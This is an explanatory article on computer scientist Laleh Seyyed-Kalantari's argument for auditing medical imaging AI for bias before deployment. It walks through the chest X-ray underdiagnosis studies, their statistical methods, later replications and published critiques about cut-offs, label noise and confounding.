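# Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari on auditing medical AI for bias before deployment

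## What Seyyed-Kalantari argues and where she has said it

Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari is a computer scientist at York University in Toronto who studies whether medical artificial intelligence works equally well for different groups of patients. Much of her research concerns programs that detect disease in medical images, especially chest X-rays. Developers usually report one accuracy figure for all the patients in a test. Seyyed-Kalantari argues that this is not enough, because a program can do well on average and still miss disease much more often in some groups than in others. She says these differences should be identified before a clinic relies on the program.

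She came to medicine from engineering. According to York University's *Dr. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, PhD*, she took a doctorate in electrical engineering at McMaster University in 2017, and in December 2019 she was still lecturing to the Acoustical Society of America on metamaterial design. From 2019 to 2022 she held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Toronto and the city's Vector Institute, an AI research centre, under Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of her chest X-ray papers. She then worked on kidney and prostate cancer imaging at the research institute of Toronto's Mount Sinai Hospital before joining York, where she leads the Responsible AI Lab. She told Werb, in *Computer scientist investigates fairness in healthcare and imaging diagnostics*, that her motive was a medical misdiagnosis of her own that took two years to resolve.

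Her stated goal is to remove barriers to "trustable deployment" of medical AI in clinics, and she expects good tools to lighten the workload of clinical staff. In 2024 she received an unrestricted gift from Google, which led to a meeting to plan joint projects, according to York University's *Lassonde prof tackles AI in health care with support from tech giant*. Google, one of her funders, has developed software that classifies chest X-rays, which is the kind of product she wants checked.

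### How an X-ray label could decide who waits

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures. To build one for chest X-rays, researchers take a large archive of past images, labeled from radiologists' reports, and adjust the program until its labels match those as closely as possible. The program then gives each new image a score for every label, and a cut-off turns each score into a yes or a no. The label "no finding" means the program detected none of the diseases on its list.

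Triage is sorting patients by urgency. A hospital short of radiologists could run every new X-ray through a classifier, put the images with suspected disease at the top of the reading list and leave those labeled "no finding" at the bottom. When the labels are right, this helps sick patients, and healthy ones only wait longer. But a sick patient wrongly labeled "no finding" waits behind people who may be less ill. If a clinic trusted the label completely, a doctor might never look at that patient's image.

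Underdiagnosis means labelling a patient who has a disease as healthy. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured it with an underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with disease whom the model labels "no finding". A rate of 0.2 means that the model labels one in five sick patients "no finding". This is the false-positive rate of the "no finding" label, a term that is easy to misread because "positive" here means that the model found no disease.

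A subgroup is a group of patients who share one attribute, such as sex, age band, race or insurance type. An intersectional subgroup is made up of patients who belong to two or more subgroups, such as Hispanic women. A fairness audit tests whether a model's errors affect some of these groups more than others. The auditor needs the model's output for each patient, a trustworthy diagnosis to compare it with, and a record of which groups the patient belongs to. Canadian health data often lack that record, a gap that has become one of Seyyed-Kalantari's themes in 2026.

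### The steps of the argument

Seyyed-Kalantari's argument starts from an observation she and her co-authors made in 2021, that researchers who build medical image classifiers commonly report results for the whole test population without breaking them down by patient group. An overall figure can hide a much higher error rate in a small group. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 sick patients, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and the model misses 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. It misses 120 patients in all, or 12%, which is close to the majority's rate even though a sick patient from the minority is three times as likely to get a false all-clear. The smaller the group, the less its errors affect the average. This example shows only that such a gap is possible, and researchers have to measure real models to find out whether they have one.

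Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider it "potentially worse" for a model to label a sick patient healthy than to give the patient the wrong disease label. A patient with the wrong disease label still reaches a clinician, who may correct the mistake using other symptoms and data, while a patient falsely labeled healthy may lose that chance. How much worse this is depends on the clinic. Being at the bottom of the list does little harm if a radiologist reads every image within the hour, but it may do a great deal if the queue runs to days. In the 2021 text, they describe both ends of that range, mentioning lower priority for a clinician's visit in one sentence and "no clinical treatment" in another. This ranking of errors also gives less weight to false alarms, which send healthy people for unnecessary tests and put them ahead of the sick in the queue.

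The third step in her argument is that the algorithms' mistakes fall more heavily on women, on Black and Hispanic patients and on people with low incomes, as Seyyed-Kalantari told Werb, citing the 2021 chest X-ray study. Part of the worry is that doctors already miss disease more often in some of these groups. The 2021 paper gives the example of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that goes undiagnosed more often in Black patients than in non-Hispanic white patients. A classifier that learns from doctors' records can repeat their missed diagnoses and may add to them. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already looked for gaps between groups in chest X-ray classifiers. It noted, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers find evidence of racial, gender, and socioeconomic bias*, that chronically underdiagnosed patients may also use health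 services less than others. If so, they have fewer later visits at which a doctor might catch the mistake.

From these steps she concludes that someone should test a model for fairness before patients depend on it. The 2020 team recommended "rigorous" fairness analyses before deployment, along with clear disclaimers about how the training data was assembled and what bias might result. Speaking for herself, Seyyed-Kalantari argues from uncertainty as much as from proven harm. She says that using the algorithms for diagnosis while "we're not sure if they're fair or not" could hurt some groups. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to deploy a tool, and a reader could accept it without believing that any particular product is biased. Her interviews do not address one drawback, which is that where radiologists are scarce, patients also wait while a useful tool is tested.

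### Interviews and talks

The fullest account in her own words is Werb's profile for York University. It is undated, but it discusses a paper published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2022, so the interview took place then or later. It contains her most pointed remark about products already on the market. She said that some radiology algorithms have approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, but that "to the best of my knowledge" no one has shown them to be fair. She did not say that the approved tools are unfair or that the FDA should have refused them.

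More recently, Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026) announced a review, published in *European Radiology* in June 2026, of how the makers of commercial radiology AI report results by demographic group. Shannon Walston, the review's first author, told the university that the reporting was inadequate for estimating subgroup bias. This assessment is consistent with the remark about missing proof, but neither shows how the products would perform in a test.

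Elsewhere in the profile, Seyyed-Kalantari says that "upon deployment of such AI models" patients "were sent home without further assessments". This makes sense as a forecast of what would happen if a clinic used the models, though the past tense could suggest that it had already happened to real people. The 2021 team trained its own classifiers on archived X-rays and counted their errors; no clinic used those classifiers on the patients in the archives.

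She also recalls that radiologists responded to the findings by asking how they could be unfair to patients they had never seen, since they sit in a dark room with the images and don't know a patient's race. She says this question led to her next project with colleagues, which found that AI models can recognise a patient's race from medical images alone.

Kelly's *Inclusive Health Care*, in the fall 2023 issue of *York University Magazine*, is a weaker source for Seyyed-Kalantari's personal views. Two of the quotations that Kelly presents as Seyyed-Kalantari's spoken words, one on the harm of underdiagnosis and one on the risk of deployment, repeat the abstract of the 2021 paper word for word, so they are the words of all five of its authors. Kelly also says the underdiagnosis study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, but it appeared in *Nature Medicine*. She attributes the errors to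 "X-ray analysts", although the study tested classifiers.

Kelly also includes advice for health-care workers. Seyyed-Kalantari suggests that, until designers build systems that reflect diverse patients and settings, workers proceed with caution, process their data before giving it to an AI system, and filter the results according to definitions of fairness introduced during training. This is hard to follow in practice, because a nurse or radiologist who uses a finished product seldom has any say in its training. It reads more like a short list of the points at which a developer can try to reduce bias. The 2021 paper is also more critical of one such remedy, setting a different cut-off for each group after training, which it says has "deep flaws".

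She also lectured regularly on the subject in the same years. She spoke on the "fairness gap" in medical image classifiers at a meetup in December 2020 and on underdiagnosis to a Stanford journal club in February 2022. She presented "We're (not) fine: Lack of fairness in AI-based medical image diagnostic tools" at the Toronto Machine Learning Summit in April 2022, and again in May at a virtual conference on AI in health care for French-speaking West African countries. The title fits her main concern, that a model will mark a sick patient as fine. She discussed race recognition on a Washington panel in April 2022 and in a podcast that The Lancet Digital Health released on 12 May 2022, with fellow guests Judy Gichoya and Leo Celi.

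### Policy work and the turn to language

CIFAR's *AI Insights for Policymakers* lists her in an expert group that advises officials at all levels of government in Canada. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the programme with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Officials can book office hours with the experts or bring them a draft policy for a technical review. Smart Prosperity Institute's *Dr. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari* dates her participation to 2024–2025.

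On 19 November 2025 CIFAR named her co-director of one of its first two AI safety "Solution Networks", research teams under the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. The network, Mitigating Dialect Bias, is separate from her medical work. It studies how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, treat Nigerian Pidgin English, which over 140 million people speak. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*, explains that models trained mostly on standard English often misclassify Pidgin as toxic or offensive. The team has $700,000 over two years to build the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin and an open-source toolkit for audits, with a network of citizens in Nigeria helping to evaluate the data and the models. Seyyed-Kalantari told Brooks that the team wants its research to bring "actual positive changes" for people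 who use these models in Africa.

Her co-director, Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University, makes the link to health care in Brock University's *Research tackles AI bias against Pidgin English* (2025), where he warns that bias against Pidgin could keep people from using medical chatbots. As in her imaging work, the auditor compares a model's errors across groups of people, but findings about dialect are not evidence about X-ray classifiers.

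In September 2026 she co-wrote three editorials on Canada's new national AI strategy, "AI for All". The closest to her medical argument is *The Lack of Race-based Data* (Dagne and Seyyed-Kalantari, 2026). They write that measuring the bias of health AI is the first step toward reducing it, and that this is difficult in Canada because the health system has no policy support for collecting data on race. An auditor who does not know which patients are Black cannot compare a model's errors on Black patients with its errors on others. Dagne and Seyyed-Kalantari acknowledge that some people oppose collecting this data because they fear surveillance and misuse, as data has been used against their communities before, and they point to community-based arrangements that address the concern. They ask the federal government for data but do not propose a compulsory audit of medical imaging tools.

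Seyyed-Kalantari and Mohanna (2026) do call for a compulsory audit in their editorial in *Inclusive AI*, but for dialect bias. The government's existing Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a procedure for evaluating automated decision systems, does not require anyone to examine dialect bias. They therefore propose a national framework with "mandatory dialect bias auditing" for AI in high-impact fields, including health care. Auditors would compare performance and decision outcomes across dialect groups, and developers would have to document the linguistic make-up of their training data and the known limits of their systems. Seyyed-Kalantari and Mohanna expect this to lower the risk that AI used in health care misunderstands a patient's description of symptoms. In the third editorial, in *Canadian Leadership for Inclusive AI Governance in the Global South*, Mohanna, Ogbuokiri and Seyyed-Kalantari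 (2026) ask Canada to support benchmarks and governance in Africa, where many countries have few people able to audit the systems they import.

Seyyed-Kalantari makes her firmest calls on regulators in co-authored work, including the proposal to make fairness checks part of regulatory approval for medical AI. On her own, she has gone no further on the record than her remark about the FDA. She is even less explicit about hospitals. VentureBeat summarized the 2020 paper's recommendation as being for "practitioners", which could equally mean the people who build models or the clinicians who use them. Mandatory dialect audits in health care would affect hospitals that use language models, but Seyyed-Kalantari and Mohanna do not specify who would have to carry them out. In 2023 she advised health-care workers to be careful. She does not demand in any of these interviews and editorials that hospitals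 audit the diagnostic tools they buy.

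## The chest X-ray evidence behind the argument

Seyyed-Kalantari's case rests mainly on two studies that share most of their classifiers. In the earlier one, *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained classifiers on each of three public archives of chest X-rays and on all three combined, then checked whether they detected each disease equally well in different groups of patients. They compared true-positive rates, the share of patients with a disease whom the classifier labels as having it. If a classifier catches 80% of pneumonia cases in men and 70% in women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

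Detection rates differed between patient groups in all three archives. Only one archive recorded race, and there the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates averaged 22.6 points across the labels and reached 44 points for pneumonia. Hispanic patients fell below the median group on 9 of 13 disease labels, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, fell below it on 10. Women did worse than men on 10 of 13, although the average sex gap was only 7.2 points. Some of the largest gaps probably reflect very small groups. In one archive the age gap for emphysema was 100 points, which means the program caught every case in one age band and none in another.

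To test whether programs do worse on groups they have seldom seen, the 2020 team compared each group's gap on a disease with its share of the patients who had that disease. They found a statistically significant link for only 6 of 33 subgroups. In one archive, women made up 45% of the images for each of three conditions, yet they trailed men by 15.5 points on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and by 7.9 points on nodules, and led by 4.7 points on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Adding more patients from a group may therefore not close its gap. Combining the archives gave the smallest average gaps for sex and age, which the team took as a sign that data from several hospitals helps. But the combined set covers only the eight labels that all three archives share, so its averages come from a shorter list of diseases.

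### How the 2021 study worked

For the *Nature Medicine* paper, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues turned from single diseases to underdiagnosis, using the same three archives.

| Archive | Hospital and years | Images | Patients | Groups recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 | Sex, age, race, insurance |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 | Sex, age |
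| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Sex, age |

The paper describes the combined dataset as 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The image count is the sum of all three archives, but the patient count is the sum of only the first two. Including the NIH patients would bring it to 160,624.

All the findings on race and insurance come from the Boston hospital. The archive there includes patients' race and insurance only if they entered intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack this information.

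The diagnoses came from software that reads radiologists' reports and marks each disease as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The researchers treated everything except "positive" as negative, and counted an image as "no finding" if it had no positive disease label. The 2020 paper had already called such labels "silver" at best, since the software can misread a report.

The team built the classifier from a 121-layer DenseNet, a standard neural network for images, that had already been trained on ordinary photographs. They set aside about a tenth of the Boston and Stanford images and a smaller share of the NIH images for testing, and made sure that no patient appeared in both training and test data. The network received only the image, not the patient's race, sex, age or insurance. The researchers trained it five times per dataset from different random starting points and averaged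 the results. Their 95% confidence intervals therefore show how much the results vary between training runs on a fixed set of test patients, but not how much they would change with other patients, which is a serious limit for small groups.

The team turned scores into labels using the same cut-off for all groups. They chose the cut-off that maximised the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct.

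The classifiers did well on the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with a label than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Average AUCs ranged from 0.805 for CheXpert to 0.859 for the combined data, at or near the best published results, so poor overall performance is unlikely to explain the gaps.

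### Three error rates and an example

Let Y be the correct label and Ŷ the model's label, where 1 means "no finding" and 0 means disease, and let s be a group. The study uses three error rates:

- The false-positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | s, Y = 0), is the share of the group's sick patients whom the model labels "no finding". This is the underdiagnosis rate.
- The false-negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | s, Y = 1), is the share of its healthy patients whom the model labels as diseased, which the paper calls overdiagnosis.
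- The false-discovery rate, P(Y = 0 | s, Ŷ = 1), is the share of the group's "no finding" labels that are wrong.

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of sick patients the model misses, while the false-discovery rate is the share of patients given an all-clear who are actually sick. An invented example with 1,000 patients in each of two groups shows how much the two rates can differ.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
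|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Sick patients labeled healthy | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Healthy patients | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |
| Healthy patients labeled healthy | 400 | 720 | 1,120 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| False-discovery rate | 20% | 8% | 12.5% |

Underdiagnosis is one and a half times as high in group B as in group A, a gap that the pooled rate of 23% hides. But 100 of the 500 patients labeled "healthy" in A are actually sick, compared with only 60 of 780 in B. Fewer people in B are sick, so the label is more often right there. An auditor would therefore worry about B when looking at underdiagnosis, but about A when looking at false discovery.

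The same reversal occurred in the real data. The 2021 classifiers tended to favor women over men and younger patients over older ones when measured by false discovery. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to differences in prevalence, the share of each group that has disease. They chose underdiagnosis as their main measure, but other researchers could reasonably choose a different one.

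### Which patients the classifiers missed

In the Boston archive, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found higher underdiagnosis rates for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid than for the comparison groups. They left out patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, because age would have distorted the comparison.

Sick patients who belonged to two of the affected groups were often missed at even higher rates. Hispanic women were missed more often than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest intersectional subgroups did not consistently have the highest rates. Lung lesions were more common among the missed patients than among sick patients in general, and pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) were less common.

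Women and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates in the CheXpert and combined data, though in CheXpert the rate peaked in a different age group, patients aged 20 to 40. The difference between the sexes in CheXpert was only slight, according to the supplement to the study's preprint, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues).

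The NIH archive showed the opposite, with the highest underdiagnosis among men and patients over 80. The 2021 paper offers several explanations. One is that only 37 test images of patients over 80 had the "no finding" label, although the paper's formula calculates the underdiagnosis rate from images without that label. The archive also contains only frontal views, and its labels came from different software. It shares only seven disease labels with the other two datasets, so "no finding" rules out a different list of diseases. The NIH hospital also admits patients because they have an illness its researchers are studying. All of these explanations are plausible, but the team did not test which of them caused the reversal. At the least, the result shows that the disadvantaged group can change with the hospital and the labels.

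### Why the authors ruled out general noise

A classifier could miss more disease in one group because it is less accurate overall for that group. Poor images, for example, might lead it to call more sick patients healthy and more healthy patients sick, which would raise both the false-negative and false-positive rates.

The researchers found that groups with more missed disease usually had fewer false alarms, as group B does in the invented example. From this they inferred that the classifiers were selectively underdiagnosing these patients. The CheXclusion results give a rough idea of how much false alarms varied between groups, since the 2021 team reused those models for every dataset except NIH. The share of healthy patients whom the classifier correctly cleared differed by 11.9 points between racial groups in the Boston archive and by 60.4 points between age bands in CheXpert.

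The opposite movement of the two error rates is sound evidence against pure noise. But the same pattern would appear if a model gave one group higher "no finding" scores across the board, so that more patients in that group, both sick and healthy, passed the shared cut-off. The two rates alone do not show why the scores are higher. Critics have pointed to differences in prevalence and label quality.

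Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also call the result bias amplification, meaning that the model adds to doctors' own missed diagnoses. A patient whose disease the radiologist missed counts as healthy in the test. The patients counted as underdiagnosed are therefore mostly those whose disease a radiologist did report, so the classifier's misses add to the radiologists'. The study did not measure how often radiologists missed disease in these archives, so this part of the argument depends on evidence from elsewhere in medicine.

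### Recognising race from an image

The classifiers never received a patient's race, so it was unclear how their errors could differ by race. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), a team that included Seyyed-Kalantari, tested whether the images themselves contain that information. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals whose images were not used in training. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

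The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance, at 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks still reached 0.94 on "no finding" images alone, and about the same after the team removed the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears. Even when the researchers filtered the images until radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays, the networks kept much of their accuracy. However, a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which is some evidence for an ordinary explanation. The team never identified the feature that the networks use.

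This makes it harder to prevent bias by withholding race from a model, and harder for a radiologist to notice when a model's errors vary by race. It does not prove that diagnosis is biased, because Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to find race, and a network trained to find pneumonia may not use the same information. They state that the work "did not establish new disparities" in performance. A few lines later, they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, a claim their experiments did not test.

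### A model trained without disease labels, and a comparison with radiologists

If the problem lay only in the disease labels, a model trained without them might avoid it. CheXzero, a vision-language model (one that links images to text), was trained instead by matching Boston X-rays with radiologists' reports on them. To diagnose pneumonia, for example, it checks whether an image fits better with "The patient has pneumonia" or "The patient has no pneumonia". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero on five archives from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

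The pattern resembled that of 2021. In the Boston data, women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 had higher underdiagnosis rates, and the rate for women aged 18 to 40 was about 20 points higher than for women over 80. Groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms. In the Spanish data, the team found a sex gap of more than 5 points in 31 of 48 findings and an age gap of more than 20 points in 45. The largest age gap, 100 points, was for a breathing tube, which is a device rather than a disease and appeared in only 163 images.

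Yang and colleagues also compared the model with three board-certified radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The earlier work lacked this comparison, so a defender of such tools could reply that doctors make unequal errors too. The model matched or beat the radiologists in overall accuracy on three conditions, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But it had larger gaps than the radiologists in missed disease between men and women, old and young, and Black and white patients. Other radiologists made the reference diagnoses by looking at the images, so these diagnoses are more trustworthy than labels that software extracts from reports.

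The study's weakness is its small sample. If the 666 images had the same racial mix as the full archive, only about 36 came from Black patients, and even fewer from Black patients with any one condition. Three radiologists are also too few to represent the profession. The result is a reason to doubt that a model as accurate as experts is also as fair, but it does not establish how much more unequal the model is than doctors in general.

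Training without disease labels did not solve the problem, although it may have helped on images like those used in training. On Boston test images, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a DenseNet trained with labels, but its gaps were generally larger on the four other archives. CheXzero still learned from doctors' reports, so any disease that doctors overlooked was also missing from its training data.

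Chavoshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested three foundation models, which are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The task was to sort 1.3 million X-rays into normal and abnormal. Adding a stronger classifier to each network raised the AUC for frontal images from 0.83–0.87 to 0.95–0.97, but gaps between demographic groups remained. The widest were between age groups, at up to 27.8 points in the rate of missed disease. The average gap in missed disease ranged from 6.7 points for the best of the three models to 8.4 for Google's.

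### Tests in 2026

Not every recent test has found a gap. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five openly available models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about NIH X-rays. They gave each sex and age band the same mix of diseases and the same share of sick patients, so that neither could create a difference between groups. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no disparity by sex or age.

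This is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. The NIH archive does not record race, and it is the one where the 2021 pattern reversed. Some of the models also output "no" for nearly everything, so their results could differ little between groups. Two of them missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax, which can kill within hours, while another detected 67% of the same cases. An audit that only compared groups could pass a model that performs equally badly for all of them.

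Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each of 13 findings on each of nine existing image networks, and gave each classifier a single cut-off for all patients. They compared racial groups within each of the two hospitals that had recorded race, Boston and Stanford. In this study a false positive means detecting a disease the patient doesn't have, whereas a false positive for "no finding" means missing a disease the patient does have.

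False-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the 117 classifiers in Boston and in 54 at Stanford. The typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in Boston and 6 at Stanford. In 60 of the Boston classifiers, about twice as many as chance would produce, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the most missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical classifier detected the finding in 50 of 100 X-rays from Hispanic patients who had it and 70 of 100 from white patients who had it. Its false-alarm rates were 13 per 100 for Hispanic patients and 28 per 100 for white patients. These differences point in the same direction as the 2021 findings, but the racial differences in missed disease were not statistically significant in either hospital as a whole.

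Lotfinia and colleagues also explain that significance is easy to overstate here because many patients have several X-rays, which resemble one another. When the team shuffled race at random among patients, about half of the false-alarm gaps were still significant under a test that treated every image as independent, compared with about 5% under a test that resampled whole patients. The 2021 confidence intervals reflect repeated training runs and do not account for this problem.

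The most important result is that the racial groups' scores were shifted relative to the shared cut-off, with no clear sign that the models were worse at telling sick from healthy patients in one group. Within either hospital, no classifier showed a significant racial difference in AUC. Changing the network or balancing its training data by race made little difference, and even a network with random, untrained settings gave the same pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest that developers examine the cut-off before they retrain a model. They did not test whether changing it would help, and they caution that they could have missed moderate differences in AUC with the samples they had. For age, AUC differed significantly in 64 of the 117 classifiers, and in those a new cut-off would generally not equalise both kinds of error.

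## Whether the study shows that the models are biased

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), all at Imperial College London, raised the problem of the shared cut-off six months after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, they accepted that the error rates differed between groups but disputed what the difference meant. They argued that the study's design was not sufficient to show underdiagnosis by an algorithm. Glocker also worked part-time for HeartFlow and Kheiron Medical Technologies, two medical imaging companies, and held stock options in both.

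The disagreement is partly about the word "bias". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define it as "differences in performance against, or in favor of, a subpopulation", so an unequal underdiagnosis rate counts as bias whatever its cause. Bernhardt and colleagues want to know whether the gap comes from the model or from the data, because the remedy depends on the cause.

### Population, prevalence and labels

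They describe three ways in which the archives may differ between patient groups:

- Population shift means that some groups are larger than others or differ in characteristics such as age. Most of the patients are white, for example.
- Prevalence shift means that disease is more common in some groups.
- Annotation shift means that the recorded diagnoses are wrong more often in some groups. This is label bias, and doctors who miss disease more often in women would cause it.

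Under population and prevalence shift, a given shadow on an X-ray still means the same disease in every group. Developers can therefore try to close the gap by resampling the data, giving some patients more weight in training or adjusting the cut-off. Label bias is harder to fix. If the same shadow is labelled "pneumonia" in men and "no finding" in women, the model has no consistent rule to learn. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

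### Why one cut-off gives unequal error rates

In CheXpert, the Stanford archive, Bernhardt and colleagues found that "no finding" applied to 7% of white women over 40 and 9% of both Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, it applied to 15% of white women, 14% of Asian women and 21% of Black women. They expect a single cut-off to produce unequal error rates when groups differ this much.

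Having more healthy patients in a group can raise its underdiagnosis rate indirectly, even though the rate counts only sick patients. A network can often recognise a patient's age, sex or race from the X-ray, and it can then learn that "no finding" is more common in some groups. Suppose an X-ray has an appearance that is five times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones. For a Black woman over 40, this appearance raises the probability of "no finding" from 9% to 33%. For a Black woman under 40, it raises the probability from 21% to 57%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model labels the younger woman "no finding" and the older woman diseased on the same evidence, so if both are sick, it misses only the younger one.

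A model can miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in one group even when the labels are correct and its probabilities are accurate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis.

Two of the 2021 authors later published evidence that fits the critics' explanation. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, again found more missed disease in Black patients than in white patients in the Boston archive when both groups had the same cut-off. But they found no significant difference in AUC or in calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match the recorded frequencies. Lotfinia and colleagues' 2026 results on race also fit that explanation.

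Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered this in the original paper. They wrote that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, since a group that the classifier misses more often is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. For triage this is a strong reply, because the younger woman in the example waits just as long even if the model's probabilities are accurate. But lowering her group's underdiagnosis rate means more false alarms among healthy young women.

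They also defended using one cut-off for everyone. A separate cut-off is hard to estimate for a small group, and the number of cut-offs grows exponentially as developers add attributes. How people describe their own race also varies with age and circumstances. Equalising the rates of both missed disease and false alarms across groups can require deliberately worsening the model for some patients. They conceded that equalising the rate of missed disease alone is easy, although the clinic would have to know each patient's group and the gap in false alarms could grow.

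The training remedies that Bernhardt and colleagues mention may also be less effective than they hoped. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods of reducing bias during training and found that the ones that equalised error rates did so by making performance worse for every group.

### When the test labels share the fault

Bernhardt and colleagues argued that biased labels make it hard to tell whether a model is biased at all, anticipating the objection that the cause of a gap doesn't matter to the patient. The 2021 team randomly split each archive into training and test images, so any systematic error in the training labels is also in the test labels.

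In an invented example, 500 of a group's 1,000 patients are sick, but doctors missed 100 of the sick patients. The records therefore list 400 patients as sick and 600 as healthy. One model finds all 500 sick patients, and another finds only the 400 that the doctors found.

| | Accurate model | Model that repeats the doctors' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients it really misses | 0 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
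| Underdiagnosis rate according to the records | 0 of 400 (0%) | 0 of 400 (0%) |
| False alarms according to the records | 100 of 600 (17%) | 0 of 600 (0%) |

Now suppose a second group has correct labels and both models label everyone in it correctly. An auditor who relies on the records would find a gap between the groups for the accurate model and none for the unfair one. This is the critics' central point, and a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a test to certify a model as fair.

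It is less damaging to the 2021 result. In the example, the doctors' missed diagnoses make the accurate model appear to raise too many false alarms, but not to miss disease. The 2021 classifiers had the opposite pattern in the disadvantaged groups, with more missed disease and fewer false alarms. If missed diagnoses were the only fault in the labels, the real gap in missed disease would probably be larger than the measured one. A false gap of the kind the study reported would require a different fault, such as healthy patients being recorded as sick more often in those groups.

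Bernhardt and colleagues also see a contradiction in the study's reasoning. Reading the gap as underdiagnosis assumes that the test labels are largely correct. The training labels come from the same records, so they must be largely correct too, and the model can't have learned its bias from them. But Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did not claim that their labels were unbiased. Their claim that the model amplifies bias requires only that most patients recorded as sick really are sick. It doesn't explain why the model misses additional patients, and prevalence could be the cause.

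### Errors made by the labelling software

Another objection is that the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports, are noisy. When the software's developers compared it with radiologists on CheXpert, it had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding", the label on which the whole study depends. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that this much noise makes the results less reliable, especially for small intersectional subgroups.

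Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves asked for careful audits of such software, since no one had tested how well it works for different groups. In a later, partial audit by Zhang and colleagues, a radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that the software had labeled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity, and judged only 64.1% of the labels correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or the combination of the two, but it did differ by age, with the most accurate labels for patients aged 18 to 40 and the least accurate for those over 80.

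This makes it less likely that the software created the gaps by race and sex. But the radiologist checked only reports labeled "no finding", while the underdiagnosis rate is calculated from patients labeled as sick. The radiologist also read the reports without seeing the images, so the check could not detect disease that the original doctor missed.

Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that this experiment cannot separate bias in the model from bias in the data. Despite these objections, they state that they are not suggesting the models are fair.

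### The objection about confounding

Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) published a separate critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, in the same journal. They work at the NIH Clinical Center, the hospital that supplied one of the three archives. Their senior author, Ronald Summers, receives royalties from several companies for patents or software licenses.

A confounder is a factor related both to a patient's group and to the model's errors. Age is an obvious candidate in these archives. If the patients in one racial group are younger on average, and the model misses more disease in young people, age explains part of the racial gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out Medicare patients and reported results for some pairs of attributes, but they did not otherwise adjust their main comparisons by race, sex and insurance for age. Lotfinia and colleagues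 found a lower detection rate for Hispanic patients among Boston patients under 40, which suggests that age doesn't explain everything.

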